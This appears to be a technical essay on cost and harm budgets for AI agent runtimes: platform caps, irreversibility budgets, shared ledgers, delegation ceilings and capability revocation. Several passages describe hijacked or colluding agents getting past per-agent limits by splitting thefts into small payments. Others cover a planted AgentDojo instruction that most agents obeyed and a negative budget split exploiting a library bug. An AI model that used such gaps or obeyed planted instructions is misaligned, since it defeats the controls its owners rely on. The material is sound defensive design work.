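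Some providers run tools inside a model call. The runtime sends one request, and the provider's model may search the web, read the results and search again before the runtime receives an answer. These searches don't pass through the gate, so it can't refuse them. The worst-case cost is also harder to calculate, because the search results add input tokens after the runtime has made its reservation. Pydantic notes that the usage figure for such a response can be the sum of several passes by the model. At settlement, the runtime can charge the tokens to the reasoning account and any fee per search to the tool account. If the searches need permission checks or a firm cost limit, the company should turn off the provider's tool and use one that runs behind its own gate.

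Rereading a large tool result is also hard to assign. If a result of 10,000 tokens stays in the context for 30 turns, the model reads 300,000 input tokens because of it, but the figure in the ledger depends on the method of counting:

- Zhang and colleagues' ledger would count 10,000 tokens, because it ignores rereading.
- Pydantic's input-token limit would count all 300,000, because it includes tokens read from the provider's cache. A limit of 100,000 would stop the run by the eleventh reading, even if nothing else was in the context.
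- In dollars, at $3 per million tokens, the cost is $0.90 without a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, it is about $0.12, leaving aside any charge for writing to the cache.

The dollar figure works best for a cost budget, and the full token count helps spot overloaded contexts. Rereading a tool result belongs in the reasoning account, but the runtime can control it most easily when the tool returns the result. The runtime could put a 1,000-token extract in the context and save the rest in a file for the agent to search. Over 30 turns, that cuts the tokens read from 300,000 to 30,000, plus whatever the searches add.

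### What platforms let users cap

Current agent software offers some of these limits. The table draws on the makers' documentation, including Camunda's reference page for an unreleased version of its business-automation software (*Type Alias*) and the guide to yaab, a small Python library (*Usage limits & run control*).

| Software | Limits on reasoning | Limits on tools | Limits covering both |
|---|---|---|---|
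| Pydantic AI | Model requests (50 by default), input, output and total tokens, input per request, model cost in dollars | Number of successful tool calls | None |
| Anthropic's toolkit | Effort level, which guides the model but isn't a cap | None separately | Tool-use turns, dollars |
| Docker's agent software | Total tokens, model cost in dollars | None separately | Working time |
| Camunda 8.10 | Model calls, total tokens | Number of tool calls | None |
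| yaab | Model calls, input, output and total tokens | Number of tool calls, in total and for each tool | Running time |

A developer can cap tokens and tool calls separately in three of the five products. None of these settings limits the processor time or memory that a tool uses, so the developer has to set those limits in the container. A cap on calls is a poor substitute, because a test suite that runs for an hour counts the same as reading one file. Pydantic AI counts only successful calls, so a tool that keeps failing never reaches the cap, however much processor time or memory it uses.

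Docker comes closest to sub-accounts. A developer can name a budget and assign it to several agents, which then share the money. If an agent has several budgets, the run stops when any of them runs out. But these budgets divide spending by agent, not by phase, and Docker has no way to transfer money between them. A run that crosses a limit ends with no offer to continue, so any cleanup has to happen earlier or outside the agent. Docker's time limit adds up the time that agents spend working, so time spent waiting for a person doesn't count.

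The period a cap covers matters as much as its unit. Anthropic's dollar cap resets when the user clears the conversation, and it doesn't count what a resumed session spent earlier. Pydantic says its per-run limits don't cover a whole day, one customer's share of an allowance or a total shared by several workers, and it offers a separate component for those spending limits.

Of the limits in the table, only yaab's per-tool limits distinguish between tools. Its example allows 12 tool calls per run, but only one customer charge and one email.

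## Budgets for side effects that cannot be undone

Limiting an agent to one customer charge, as yaab can, doesn't limit the size of that charge. A purchasing agent might draft an order, place an order, or sign a three-year supply contract. Each takes one tool call and perhaps a hundred tokens. The company can cancel the draft at no cost and can probably get back part of the price of an unwanted order, but it may be bound by the contract for three years.

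A cap on money, such as the invoice agent's $60,000 payment budget, is better, but it counts a dollar paid to a supplier who refunds mistakes the same as a dollar sent to a thief. A cap low enough to limit theft also blocks many harmless payments.

In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose a budget for the loss likely to remain from each side effect after a company has done what it can to undo it. The runtime adds up these likely losses across all the company's agents (its fleet) and refuses any side effect that would push the total over the budget.

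### Charging for the loss that remains

How much loss remains depends on the kind of action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing outside the agent, those with an exact undo, those the agent can only compensate for, and those with no remedy. Once an agent has taken an action that needs compensation, no later step can avoid the resulting loss. An exact undo is rarer than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, require that someone recorded the earlier state, that the agent is allowed to restore it, and that no outsider saw or acted on the change. Deleting a public message is therefore not an exact undo if an outsider has read it.

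Nobody knows the remaining loss in advance, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treat it as a range of possible losses and charge near the top of the range:

c_γ(e) = the γ-quantile of the loss remaining from side effect e

With γ at 0.95, the loss exceeds the charge in only 5% of cases. In one example, a company recovers 75% of an order's value on average but loses more than 52% in the worst 5% of cases, so the charge is 52% of face value. A $50,000 order uses $26,000 of budget, although the average loss is $12,500.

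A pricing service outside the agent sets the charge, so the model can't influence it. The service uses a trusted specification that lists each tool's type of side effect, the company's maximum exposure, and how to reverse the effect. The runtime works out the type from the tool's identity and the address and format of the request, and later checks it against the receipt. A hijacked agent can therefore request an irreversible bank transfer but can't label it refundable. If the runtime can't identify the type of side effect, it applies the highest charge among the types that fit.

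Admission works much like reserving money for a model call, except that the charge has to fit in several ledgers:

1. The pricing service computes the charge.
2. The runtime finds the ledgers for the agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the customer, which is the company that owns the fleet.
3. If the charge would take any of these ledgers over its budget, counting both open reservations and past charges, the runtime refuses the action.
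4. Otherwise it reserves the charge on all of them, in the same indivisible step as the checks, and later confirms or cancels the reservation.

Suppose the customer's budget is $250,000 a day and agents keep proposing $50,000 orders, each of which reserves $26,000 of the budget. Nine orders reserve $234,000. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the runtime refuses it, regardless of which agents placed the first nine. The remaining $16,000 is enough for an order of just over $30,000.

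Reserving and confirming a charge on three ledgers took 2.6 microseconds in a speed test that ran in one machine's memory and saved nothing to disk. A ledger shared between machines would also need to write a log and exchange messages.

### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent has a rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000, though a typical order is about $15,000. The company can tolerate losing $250,000 in a day of 1,000 ticks. A supplier's price alert then gives every agent a reason to buy now, and for 50 ticks each agent is a hundred times more likely than usual to propose an order. With these settings, the agents would propose about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

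With only the limits on each agent, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. With a shared budget equal to that tolerance, it never did. The pattern held as the fleet grew:

| Agents | Loss with per-agent limits, relative to tolerance | Loss with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 times | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | About 0.48 |
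| 1,000 | 48 times | About 0.48 |

Most of this table is arithmetic. A full ledger charges 0.52 for every dollar of orders, and the average loss is 0.25, so the average loss is 0.48 of the amount charged. The figure of 48 depends on keeping the tolerance at $250,000 while the fleet grows twentyfold, and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents could probably afford to lose more. The simulation does show how easily a company could miss the problem, since per-agent limits that were safe with ten agents failed with fifty without anyone breaking a rule.

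A circuit breaker is a simpler alternative that stops the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were reported immediately, they reached 1.03 times the tolerance, and the company could buy roughly twice as much as under the budget. With a reporting delay of 50 ticks, the length of the alert, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. The delay is more realistic because a company usually learns how much of an order it can recover long after placing it.

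An attacker might also try to split one large theft into many small payments. In the simulation, colluding agents moved $1.5 million in transfers small enough to pass the per-agent limits, which took total losses to 3.9 times the tolerance. Under the shared budget they moved $459,000, no matter how finely they split it, because ten $5,000 transfers use as much of the budget as one $50,000 transfer.

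Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, found the same weakness in a gate that sets aside a reserve for each risky action. The gate refused a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675 and the budget was 500. Ten $50 coupons went through with no reserve at all, because each was small enough to be exempt. Chen's repair computes the reserve from the running total E that the agent has given to one customer:

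reserve = 1.5 × (E − 50), when E is above 50

Ten coupons now need 675 as well. If the gate applied the formula to one coupon at a time, it would still release the first seven, so the repaired gate calculates the requirement for the whole batch before releasing any coupons.

The $459,000 theft uses about $239,000 of the budget, which leaves the honest agents almost nothing. The totals also imply that the simulation recovers 75% of the stolen money on average, as if the thief were an ordinary supplier. If the company recovered none of it, this theft alone would cost 1.8 times the company's tolerance. A final transfer therefore needs a much higher charge than an order does.

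Charging by type also allows more work. On a mix of refundable and final actions, a budget with separate charges for each type admitted 1.8 times as much value as a cap on face value. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

### When the budget runs out

A budget equal to the tolerance let through all the ordinary buying before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Many of the refused orders may have been good, since prices really were rising. After the alert, ordinary buying also stopped until the budget reset. Doubling the budget let the agents buy more, but the fleet then exceeded the tolerance in 33% of runs. The simulation never returned refunds to the budget, so it probably overstates how much useful work a company would lose.

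A refused action may be urgent, for example when a factory will stop tomorrow without a part but the agents have spent the day's budget responding to the price alert. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would send the order to a person, who can approve it from a separate allowance. The ordinary budget stays the same, and the log records who accepted the extra risk. When an approver could let through 50 actions in each budget period, 93% of the work after the alert went ahead, and exposure rose by $75,000.

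This is a reasonable answer for a factory part, although the simulation doesn't model how quickly or how well people decide. It doesn't work for an agent that has seconds to shut down a server that is leaking data, because the charge covers the loss from acting but not the loss from failing to act. A runtime could exempt a short list of emergency actions, but an attacker would then try to trigger them.

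One agent can also use up a budget that others need. In the simulation, an innocent workflow's throughput fell to 48% when it shared a ledger with a rogue workflow. Giving each workflow its own ledger, capped at 60% of the customer's budget, raised that to 89%. With a $250,000 budget, the runtime would refuse the rogue workflow's sixth $50,000 order and keep $120,000 for the other workflows.

Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount the colluding agents took from $459,000 to $200,000. But 5% is $12,500, which covers an order of about $24,000, so no agent could place the $50,000 orders that the company allows. Sub-budgets mostly prevent one agent from using up the budget it shares with others, but like fixed shares, they can leave money unused.

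An attacker might also empty a budget to stop the agents rather than to steal. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, uses the name "irreversibility budget" for a simpler scheme for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1, and an agent must stop when its total reaches a limit set by its commander. Sahoo warns that an enemy could trigger safety restrictions to put the agents out of action. A competitor could do the same to the purchasing fleet with a false price alert. Workflow ledgers would limit the damage to the purchasing workflow, but that workflow would still stop.

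An attacker can instead wait for the budget to reset. A campaign spread over three budget periods got 72% of its spending through. Adding a longer-term limit either stopped everything or made no difference.

### Wrong prices and shared losses

The ledger guarantees that the total of the charges stays within the budget. Whether the losses do as well depends on the charges, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways for them to be wrong:

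| Error in the charges | Runs in which losses exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
| Colluding agents' final transfers carry a "refundable" label | 77% |
| Recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the price alert | 59% |
| The same fall, but the runtime raises its charges five ticks later | 39% |

With charges set at four times the correct level, the fleet could carry out only 5% of the value of the actions it proposed. A company would notice that within a day, but it wouldn't notice that charges were too low until the losses arrived, so it's safer to start high.

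The third row is the most worrying, because each charge was correct for an ordinary day. If all fifty agents buy from the same supplier, the price falls back, and the supplier refuses fifty cancellations at once, orders charged at 0.52 of their value lose 0.75 of it on average. If those orders filled the ledger, the loss would be 1.44 times the budget. Raising the charges ten ticks into the alert was no better than never raising them.

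Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded agent runs from the benchmarks τ-bench and AgentDojo. Agents given the same τ-bench task took the same external action far more often than chance would predict. In AgentDojo, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action.

They conclude that their simulated scenario is the common case, but the traces are evidence only that agents act together. The τ-bench result is hardly surprising, since agents that receive the same refund request ought to make the same refund. A shared budget already handles agents that act together. It fails when their losses also become harder to recover together, which benchmark runs don't measure.

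There are theoretical reasons to expect shared losses. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, argue that agents built on one model share its faults, so adding agents doesn't average the risk away. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, put a number on this for insurers. If a shared failure has probability q and raises the average loss from L to M, the variance of the average loss can't fall below

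q(1 − q)(M − L)²

If there is a 1% chance of a failure that raises the average loss per agent from $1,000 to $50,000, the standard deviation of that average stays near $4,900 no matter how many agents the insurer covers.

Someone also has to decide how much of the budget each tool call uses. Waghmare and Sufi used AI help to label 536 tools on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then rated 148 of them and agreed with the labels on 75, choosing a more severe level for 67 and a milder one for six. His ratings weren't independent, since he mostly approved ones that an AI had suggested, but the disagreement is still large for a five-level scale. The hints that tool makers publish weren't a reliable guide either, since they differed from the labels on 118 of 481 tools.

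Some of this disagreement comes from the tools, because the same action can be recoverable in one tool but not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, and the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Undoing an action can also cause harm. Restoring the saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake along with everything a colleague had written since.

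Dollar amounts are even harder to set. Xu and colleagues based theirs on 31 public incidents because, they note, insurers have no settled claims for losses caused by agents. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 labels, which supports the categories but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, not the sizes of the losses. They consider pricing defensible only for agents with a narrow role and comparable past runs. A general assistant with a web browser and a command line doesn't meet that condition, but the purchasing and invoice agents do. A company could start with high charges for those agents' few tools and adjust the charges using receipts.

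Receipts won't help with rare disasters, and a budget that charges the 95th-percentile loss can miss them. Suppose a clean-up command does no harm 96% of the time and destroys $1 million of data the other 4%. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could run it repeatedly without using any of its budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler mention an alternative, expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases and would charge $800,000 per run. This is clearly the better choice for irreversible actions, though someone still has to know that the 4% risk exists.

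### Blast radius down a delegation chain

Muruaga budgets for harm in a different way, by limiting how much damage each agent in a delegation chain could do. Every resource gets a blast-radius score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope measures how many people and systems an action on the resource would affect. The session starts with a ceiling on the total score, and by default each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7. With a ceiling of 1.0 and nothing yet spent, the agents in a chain could reach the following:

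| Resource | Score | First agent (1.0) | Its sub-agent (0.7) | The next one (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's calendar entry | 0.14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared team document | 0.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's personal record | 0.72 | Yes | No | No |
| Email to an outsider | 0.78 | Yes | No | No |
| Production database | 0.88 | Yes | No | No |

A parent's past use counts against its sub-agent's budget. If the first agent has already changed the team document, its sub-agent has only 0.30 left, which is enough only for the calendar entries in this table.

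The shrinking ceiling wouldn't have limited the fleet's total spending after the price alert. Muruaga's proof covers a single chain, and the runtime keeps separate totals for each session, so fifty purchasing agents in fifty sessions would have fifty ceilings. A company could combine a shared ledger for the fleet's total with a shrinking ceiling that keeps any one sub-agent from spending much of it. Muruaga also caps the number of irreversible actions, and in one test the gate refused a third transfer when the limit was two, but a cap on the number of actions doesn't limit the size of each one.

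### One scale for unlike harms

On Muruaga's scale, seven changes to calendar entries add up to 0.98, more than the 0.88 for the production database, though any company would rather have seven calendar entries changed than lose its database. The scores rank resources sensibly, but adding them up assumes that enough small harms equal a large one, and Sahoo's scores have the same flaw.

Dollar costs can be added together, but some harms have no dollar price. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between a leaked customer record, a dollar and a breach of the rules, and that fixing one "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Chen writes that reversing a commitment to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget", yet Chen's gate sets a reserve for such commitments and releases them once the budget is large enough.

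Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose keeping separate balances for money, data loss, downtime and legal exposure where these can't be converted into one another, and requiring an action to fit within each balance. This removes the need for an exchange rate between them, just as a runtime limits memory separately from dollars. Someone still has to decide how many customer records the fleet may put at risk in a day. That is also a value judgement, but it is written down, so a manager can dispute it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler didn't test separate balances, so nobody knows how much useful work the extra limits would block.

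The harder objection is that some harms shouldn't be allowed any budget. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a bank's capital works because later income can replace lost money, while no reserve can make leaked data secret again. They conclude that only prevention helps against irreversible harm. An irreversibility budget prevents some harm, because the runtime refuses actions that would exceed it, but it allows any action that fits. If a company wouldn't accept a harm even once, the right budget is zero, and the simplest way to enforce that is not to grant the capability.

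Waghmare and Sufi suggest a similar policy. An agent may spend a pre-approved budget on actions that the company can compensate for at a known cost. It must ask a person each time about actions that are hard to recover from, and it never takes irreversible ones on its own. Applied strictly, this policy would stop the invoice agent from making any payment that the bank can't return.

The company can relax the rule by changing the tool. *Revisable by Design* recommends adding ways to compensate for an action and delaying irreversible steps. If the bank held each payment for an hour before sending it, then during that hour the finance manager could cancel a payment to a hijacked supplier, and the runtime could deduct much less from the budget for the payment.

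## Whether a budget should itself be a capability

An agent can't make a payment if its budget is zero or if nobody has granted it the capability to pay, so a designer might ask whether a runtime needs both budgets and capabilities. So far, the invoice agent's runtime has kept a grant table of whom the agent may pay and a ledger of how much it may still spend. Merging them would leave less to keep consistent, and the finance manager could stop a hijacked agent by taking away its budget.

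Existing systems connect budgets and capabilities in three ways. Some write the budget into the capability as a field. Some make the budget an object that an agent holds and can hand to another agent. Others keep a separate ledger, so that an action needs both a capability and enough budget left in the ledger.

### A field in the capability

AgentCap's tokens include a call budget and are signed, so an agent can't raise the budget. But the signed number is fixed, and a token for ten calls still shows a budget of ten after the seventh call, so the gateway has to check the remaining budget in its own records.

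Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, applies the same idea to money. In the example, a signed receipt lets a purchasing agent spend up to $2,500 in one day without asking a person each time. Separate counts would multiply that limit, so every server that accepts the receipt must use one shared store, which computes

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

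Without that store, Schrock writes, the signed receipt is only "replayable budget metadata". A budget field therefore lets any server verify the starting amount but doesn't replace the ledger.

The store moves a payment's amount from reserved to consumed just before the request is sent to the bank, and doesn't return it if the outcome remains unknown. Each reservation also has a deadline for sending the request, so a crashed agent can't tie up money indefinitely. These rules suit payments, whose amounts are known in advance, better than model calls, which usually cost less than the amount reserved.

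Schrock's document is an individual Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF. As of December 1, 2026, the latest version was 06, dated September 9, and no IETF publication stream had taken it up. It expires on March 13, 2027. The prototype doesn't yet support all the required fields, and nobody has built an independent implementation.

### An object that an agent holds

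In KeyKOS, a process can run only if it holds a key to a meter, a kernel object that contains an amount of processor time. Each meter draws on a superior meter, so emptying one stops every process that depends on it. Newer versions of seL4 have a similar object called a scheduling context, which provides a fixed amount of processor time in each period, such as 2 milliseconds in every 10. A thread without one can't run. A thread can lend its context to a service that it calls, so the service's work uses up the caller's time.

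Making the budget itself a capability works well for processor time because the permission to run only needs to specify an amount. Supplier payments are different because a $5,000 budget doesn't determine whom the agent may pay. Model tokens are more like processor time, at least if the company doesn't mind which model the agent uses.

Khan's budget tool, which reserves the worst-case cost before each model call, represents the budget as an object in Rust. Rust gives each value one owner. When a program passes a value to another function, the compiler normally rejects any later use by the old owner, unless the value's type allows copying. Khan's Budget type doesn't allow copying. Spending uses up the old budget and returns a smaller one. Splitting a budget uses it up and returns two that add up to the original, and merging turns two back into one. Creating a budget from nothing requires a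 special token, so a reviewer can find every place where the program creates one this way.

### Three sub-agents and one counter

To see what the type adds, Khan had three sub-agents call Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same moment under a shared cap. Each program estimated that a call would cost $0.00031, and in the first four versions below it actually cost $0.00023. Each version ran 30 times:

| Version | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls per run | Spent per run |
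|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | $0.0006 | 30 of 30 | 3 | $0.00069 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | $0.0006 | 0 | 1 | $0.00023 |
| Rust type, split three ways | $0.0006 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Rust type, split three ways | $0.0010 | 0 | 3 | $0.00069 |
| Rust, shared counter with a lock | $0.0006 | 0 | 1 | $0.00001 (shorter prompt) |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents read the counter before any had recorded a cost, so all three calls passed the budget check. Together the calls cost only $0.00069, so the faulty program stays under a cap of $0.0010. A developer who tests it with a generous cap would miss the bug. The 30 runs were nearly identical, as in Khan's test of five common limits, so they don't show how often the bug occurs in practice.

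The locked counters enforced the cap as well as the Rust type did, and with a cap of $0.0006 the Python counter got more done. Splitting that cap three ways gave each sub-agent $0.0002, less than the estimated cost of a call, so the program refused all three calls even though the undivided cap would have covered two. Fixed shares for reasoning and tools can cause the same waste.

With the budget type, the faulty program doesn't compile. Khan tried writing the unlocked version in Rust by giving one budget to two sub-agents, by copying the budget, and by spending from the parent's budget after splitting it, and the compiler rejected all three. In Python the faulty program runs and looks correct, so the cap depends on a developer remembering to add the lock. For a single agent the type made no difference, since a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimates also enforced the cap.

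The protection works only within a single Rust process, and Khan found that none of the 21 agent frameworks and related projects in the catalogue of overruns was written in Rust. A Rust dependency that uses "unsafe" features could also forge a budget.

When Khan added the tool to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, the budget was a shared pool, and the compiler stopped only the individual reservations from being copied. Four sub-agents made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls and spent $0.04 of a $0.05 cap. Using the type for reservations is probably better than using it to split the budget, because the sub-agents can share whatever is left. But this is only one deployment, and the pool works much like a ledger.

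### A separate ledger

In *Agent libOS*, the budget is one of six conditions that must all hold before the runtime carries out an operation:

1. The agent's process is live.
2. The agent holds a capability for the operation.
3. The operation is within any limit that the host has set for the task.
4. A fixed policy or a person approves it.
5. The budget covers it.
6. It goes through one of the runtime's own typed operations, which check the resource's identity.

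Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. A person's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures".

Keeping the budget separate from the capability lets different people change the two records. An accountant can raise the invoice agent's payment budget without restoring a permission that the security team has withdrawn, and the security team can withdraw a permission without correcting the accounts. The drawback is that the runtime has to coordinate the two checks, which is why *Agent libOS* checks the capability again just before sending.

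In the full test of the system, unauthorised effects and wrongful refusals both came to 0 out of 119. That result covers all the conditions together, so it doesn't show how much the budget check contributed.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Attenuation keeps each child's budget no larger than its parent's, but several children can still exceed it together. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, add a conservation rule. For each resource, such as tokens or web searches, the total that all the agents consume must not exceed the budget B:

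c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

The runtime typically holds back 10–15% of the budget and divides the rest equally, by estimated difficulty, or by what the agents request. When an agent finishes, its unused share goes into a common pool:

available = amount held back + (share − amount used), added up over all finished agents

Suppose a run has $20, holds back $2 and gives three sub-agents $6 each. If one finishes after spending $4, its unspent $2 returns to the pool, which then has $4 for the other two.

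Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with a researcher, an analyst and a writer working in sequence, and found no violations. In one trial, however, an agent used 56,000 tokens against a share of 40,000 before the runtime halted it. This did not count as a violation because the runtime enforced the rule on the shares it handed out, which never added up to more than the total. It counted tokens only after each call, so an agent could exceed its own share. If the other two agents had used all of theirs, the run might have exceeded its total as well.

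Checking beforehand prevents this, and Khan found that Ye and Tan's software can do so. In a test with a $0.02 cap, the software allowed one call and refused the next, as the Rust type did.

The headline result in *Agent Contracts* is a 90% cut in average token use on 70 programming problems, from 34,606 to 3,461. This is weak evidence for token budgets because the agents with a contract had a cap of 50,000 tokens, about 14 times their average use. They were also limited to three rounds of revisions instead of six, and their prompts showed the remaining budget. Most of the saving probably came from those two changes. The agents with a contract also solved fewer problems, 52.9% against 60.0%, although that gap could be due to chance.

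Concordat is a Python library that offers a model only the tools permitted at the current stage of a conversation. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same money. A child also can't have an unlimited budget for anything that is limited for its parent.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) reports a bug in version 0.0.3, which accepted negative amounts. A parent with 50,000 tokens could hand a child −10,000 and be left with 60,000. The two allowances would still add up to 50,000, so a check of the total would have passed. This matters if a model can choose the size of the split, because a hijacked model could choose a negative one.

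Version 0.0.4 requires every amount to be finite and not negative. It also stops runs when their dollar budget is empty, which the earlier version failed to do. Khan's type can't have this bug because it stores the budget as an unsigned whole number. Sikaroudi's experiments test whether agents wait for a customer's confirmation before making changes, so they don't measure how the budget splits perform.

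### Empty budgets, unspent money and open reservations

The table compares Schrock's draft for the budget field, Khan's type for the object, and *Agent libOS* for the ledger.

| Question | Field | Object | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an empty budget revoke the capability? | No | No | No |
| Where does unspent money go after a revocation? | It stays in the revoked capability, where nobody can use it | To the parent, if the child hands it back; otherwise it is lost | It stays in the ledger |
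| Can an agent with money but no permission act? | No | Yes, unless a separate gate checks permissions | No |
| Can a reservation outlive a revoked capability? | Yes, but the payment can't leave | Yes, since nothing links the two | Yes, but the payment can't leave |

**Empty budgets.** Ye and Tan's design is the exception in the first row, because using up any one resource ends the agent's whole contract, including its right to use its tools. This is simple but harsh, since a research agent that runs out of web searches could no longer write its report. In seL4, a thread that uses up its processor time only waits for the next period.

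An empty budget also doesn't reliably stop an agent. Settlement can refill the budget. For example, if the agent's last model call reserved $0.36 and cost $0.18, the unused $0.18 goes back into the budget as soon as the call returns. The agent can still perform free operations too, so the invoice agent could read every invoice with no payment budget.

Sub-agents are a bigger problem because Schrock's draft counts money given to a child as spending by the parent. If the invoice agent passed all $60,000 to its two sub-agents, its own balance would be zero, but they could still pay out the full amount. The draft therefore states that an exhausted budget isn't revocation. Revoking a parent also blocks its descendants only if the issuer signed the capability in "cascade" mode. In "direct" mode, the sub-agents keep the authority they have already received.

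A revoked child's unspent money should normally go back to the account it came from. If the manager revokes only one sub-agent's capability, the money returns to the invoice agent's account. If she also distrusts the invoice agent, the money should skip that account and go to the company's, because otherwise revoking the sub-agent would give a hijacked agent more to spend. Ye and Tan's common pool makes the money available to the other agents in the run, which is efficient when an agent has finished normally but risky when someone has revoked it.

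Khan's type checks whether a call fits the budget but not whether the agent is allowed to make it. That is acceptable when the only thing an agent can buy is model calls. Using the type for payments without a separate permission check would bring back ambient authority, because any agent with money could pay anyone.

An open reservation can safely remain after the capability is gone, as long as the runtime treats it only as a record and not as permission to send. If a payment has already left for the bank, the record has to remain, because the money may be gone.

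### The finance manager's revocation under each design

Suppose the invoice run has its payment budget of $60,000, and the agent gave each of its two sub-agents $12,000. At three o'clock the finance manager revokes the payment capability because of the break-in at the supplier's mailbox. The money then stands as follows:

| Amount | Status |
|---|---|
| $22,000 | Paid by the invoice agent |
| $4,000 | Sent by the first sub-agent; the bank hasn't replied |
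| $2,500 | Reserved by the second sub-agent; the payment hasn't left |
| $31,500 | Unspent: $14,000 with the invoice agent, $8,000 with the first sub-agent and $9,500 with the second |

**With a budget field**, the result depends on the mode the issuer signed. In cascade mode, all three agents lose the right to pay. The $4,000 stays consumed. The store blocks the $2,500 payment and returns the money to the second sub-agent's balance, leaving a total of $34,000 stuck in revoked capabilities.

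To pay the remaining suppliers, the manager must issue a new capability and work out its budget herself. If she repeats the original $60,000, the run could pay out $86,000 in all. In direct mode, the sub-agents could pay another $20,000 without her. Schrock's prototype checks for revocation when an agent reserves money but does not yet check again before the payment leaves, so the $2,500 would go out even in cascade mode.

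Suppose the runtime uses a **budget object** of Khan's type for supplier payments and a separate gate for permissions. Revoking the capability makes the gate refuse all three agents, but they keep their budgets. When the sub-agents finish, they can return their $8,000 and $9,500, which the invoice agent can merge with its own $14,000. If a sub-agent crashes before returning its share, the run loses that money.

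In Khan's design, a failed call also forfeits its reservation, so the $2,500 would disappear from the budget even though no supplier received it. These losses can't cause overspending, but they may leave invoices unpaid. The manager also can't take the money back, since only its current owner can return it. If the three agents drew on a KeyKOS meter, she could stop them all by emptying it.

**With a separate ledger**, the manager deletes the grant, and all three agents fail the capability check even though $31,500 is available. The runtime checks the $2,500 payment again before sending it and cancels its reservation because the capability is gone, which raises the available balance to $34,000. The runtime has no bank receipt for the $4,000, so it counts that money as spent.

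Once the manager has dealt with the break-in, she can grant a new payment capability that leaves out the affected supplier. The agents then continue with the same $34,000, so the run still can't pay out more than $60,000, and she doesn't have to calculate anything. This makes the ledger the best of the three designs for payments. A type like Khan's is still useful inside the runtime, where it can stop a programmer from accidentally copying a reservation.

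The ledger works only if every agent's payments go through it. If one sub-agent ran at the outside accounting firm and paid suppliers from there, the company's ledger couldn't check each payment. Schrock's draft would then allow only a separate limit for each server, or a capability that a single server accepts. The company could deduct $12,000 from its ledger in advance and give the firm's agent a capability for that amount. After a revocation, the company shouldn't return the unspent part to its budget until the firm has confirmed that no payment is still on its way.
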